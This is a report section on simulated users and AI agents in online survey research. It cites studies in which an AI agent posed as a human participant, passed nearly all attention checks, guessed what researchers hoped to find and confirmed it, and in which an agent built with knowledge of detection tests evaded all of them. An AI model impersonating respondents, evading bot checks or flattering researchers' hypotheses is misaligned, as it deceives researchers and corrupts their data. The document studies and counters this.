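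*What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) is the closest test to a post-task questionnaire. It used 12 real studies in which 3,431 participants looked at a design, clicked where they would start a task, and answered questions about things like their confidence, the ease of the task and their willingness to use the product. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions. The distribution of its answers differed significantly from people's on 45% of the closed questions. The answers to the other 55% didn't necessarily match, for the reasons given above. GPT-4.1's most common answer was the same as people's on only half of the closed questions.

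On the rating scales, GPT's most common answer was the highest or second-highest option, whatever the question. People's answers were sometimes split into two camps, sometimes negative and sometimes nearly unanimous. A simulated questionnaire like this would give a confusing design and a good one similar scores. More detailed personas and a newer reasoning model, GPT-5.2, didn't fix the problem. All three authors work at UXtweak, which runs a user research platform, so they have a commercial interest in the result, but their human data came from ordinary customers' studies.

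Researchers already use simulated ratings. *Avenir-UX* (2026) introduces a tool whose simulated user fills in the System Usability Scale after trying a website. Researchers usually interpret that score by comparing it with norms from more than 5,000 human responses, which makes sense only if simulated users use the scale as people do. *BlossomPsy* (2026), a study of a conversational personality test, uses simulated participants more cautiously, to try the system on a wider range of personalities, and keeps human volunteers as its main reference. Simulated users can also find problems that a researcher can check directly, such as a broken button or a question that makes no sense.

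### When paid participants use AI

Researchers who recruit people online may get simulated answers without asking for them. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI program that posed as a survey participant and passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions that any careful reader should get right. On three personality and attitude scales, its answers had Cronbach's alphas of 0.99, 0.70 and 0.49, with the lowest on a scale where the model refused to endorse some items. A high alpha therefore doesn't show that a person filled in the questionnaire. Westwood also found that the program could guess what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that confirmed it.

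This shows what is possible but not how often it happens. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) put 12 detection tests in one survey. They gave it to 211 people in person, several AI agents (programs that can operate a browser on their own) and participants from seven online panels. Five of the tests flagged very few of the people surveyed in person but many of the agents. The table shows the share of each sample that failed at least one of these five tests.

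| Sample | Number of responses | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

These figures are rough. With about 100 responses, Verasight's true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 15%. Zhang and colleagues describe Prolific's rate as comparable to that of people tested in person because the difference isn't statistically significant, but the data are consistent with a rate up to about 7 percentage points higher. Failing a test also doesn't prove that a program answered, since a person who pastes in text can fail too.

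The best single test for detecting AI agents flagged responses that were typed unusually fast or evenly, or pasted in ways people don't normally paste. It caught every agent that had only simple instructions and flagged no one tested in person. The other tests were questions that are easy for an AI and very hard for a person, two kinds of hidden instruction that only a program would read, and reCAPTCHA, Google's bot test. None of the tests caught an agent built with full knowledge of them, but completing a survey with that agent cost $6.23, and each survey paid $1.

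### The panels' replies

Panel companies and some survey researchers think the alarm is exaggerated. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood showed only that a program can finish a survey when given the link. To earn money on a panel, it would also have to open an account, build a believable history and avoid the company's checks for suspicious patterns. They also object that Westwood withheld the program's code, so nobody can test the claims. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply.

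Prolific also funded a larger study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, with 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It found signs of automated answers in 11% to 16% of MTurk responses and at most 1% of those from each other platform. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detection tool was Prolific's own, and in a trial it classified all 125 AI surveys and all 124 human ones correctly. Westwood declined to work on the study and pointed out that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and hadn't let outside researchers examine the tool.

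The 1% and the 6% to 20% that Zhang and colleagues found on most panels are probably compatible, because Prolific's tool looks for programs that take the whole survey, while the typing test also picks up people who get an AI to write some of their answers, which seems to be much more common. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, found that 45% of participants in a pilot on Prolific copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Not all of them were using AI, but some answers were obviously AI-written, such as one that began "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

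AI help with a post-task questionnaire affects comments more than ratings, because ticking a number is easier than asking an AI which one to tick. AI-written comments would probably be fluent, positive and vague, which is a problem for studies like the one on the laptop adviser Cleo, where novices' comments about confusing terms helped to explain their ratings.

Fully automated answers affect the ratings. Programs that give every chatbot the same score shrink the gap between two versions, just as people who always tick the same number do. Programs that guess which version the researchers favour can widen it. If they supply a tenth of the responses and rate that version one point above the other, a true gap of 0.50 in its favour becomes 0.55. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, the average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 in person. Removing the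 flagged responses lowered the MTurk average to 1.22.

Attention checks are still worth including because most bad data comes from people. In the Prolific study, differences in human answer quality between platform types mattered several times more than AI did. The automated responses on MTurk were also inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, more like older bots than language models, and a simple check can catch responses like these.

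Chatbot researchers have an advantage over other survey researchers because their participants type to the chatbot before rating it, and a log of how they typed could reveal that a participant is a program without adding a question. Rilla and colleagues also report that asking people not to use AI and blocking copy and paste reduce AI use somewhat, although up to 24% of participants in one study used it after being asked not to. Supervised video sessions are the most secure option and the most expensive, so a team might use them for a small part of its sample and check whether those people's ratings resemble the rest. With a small supervised group, a non-significant difference would be weak evidence that the ratings match.
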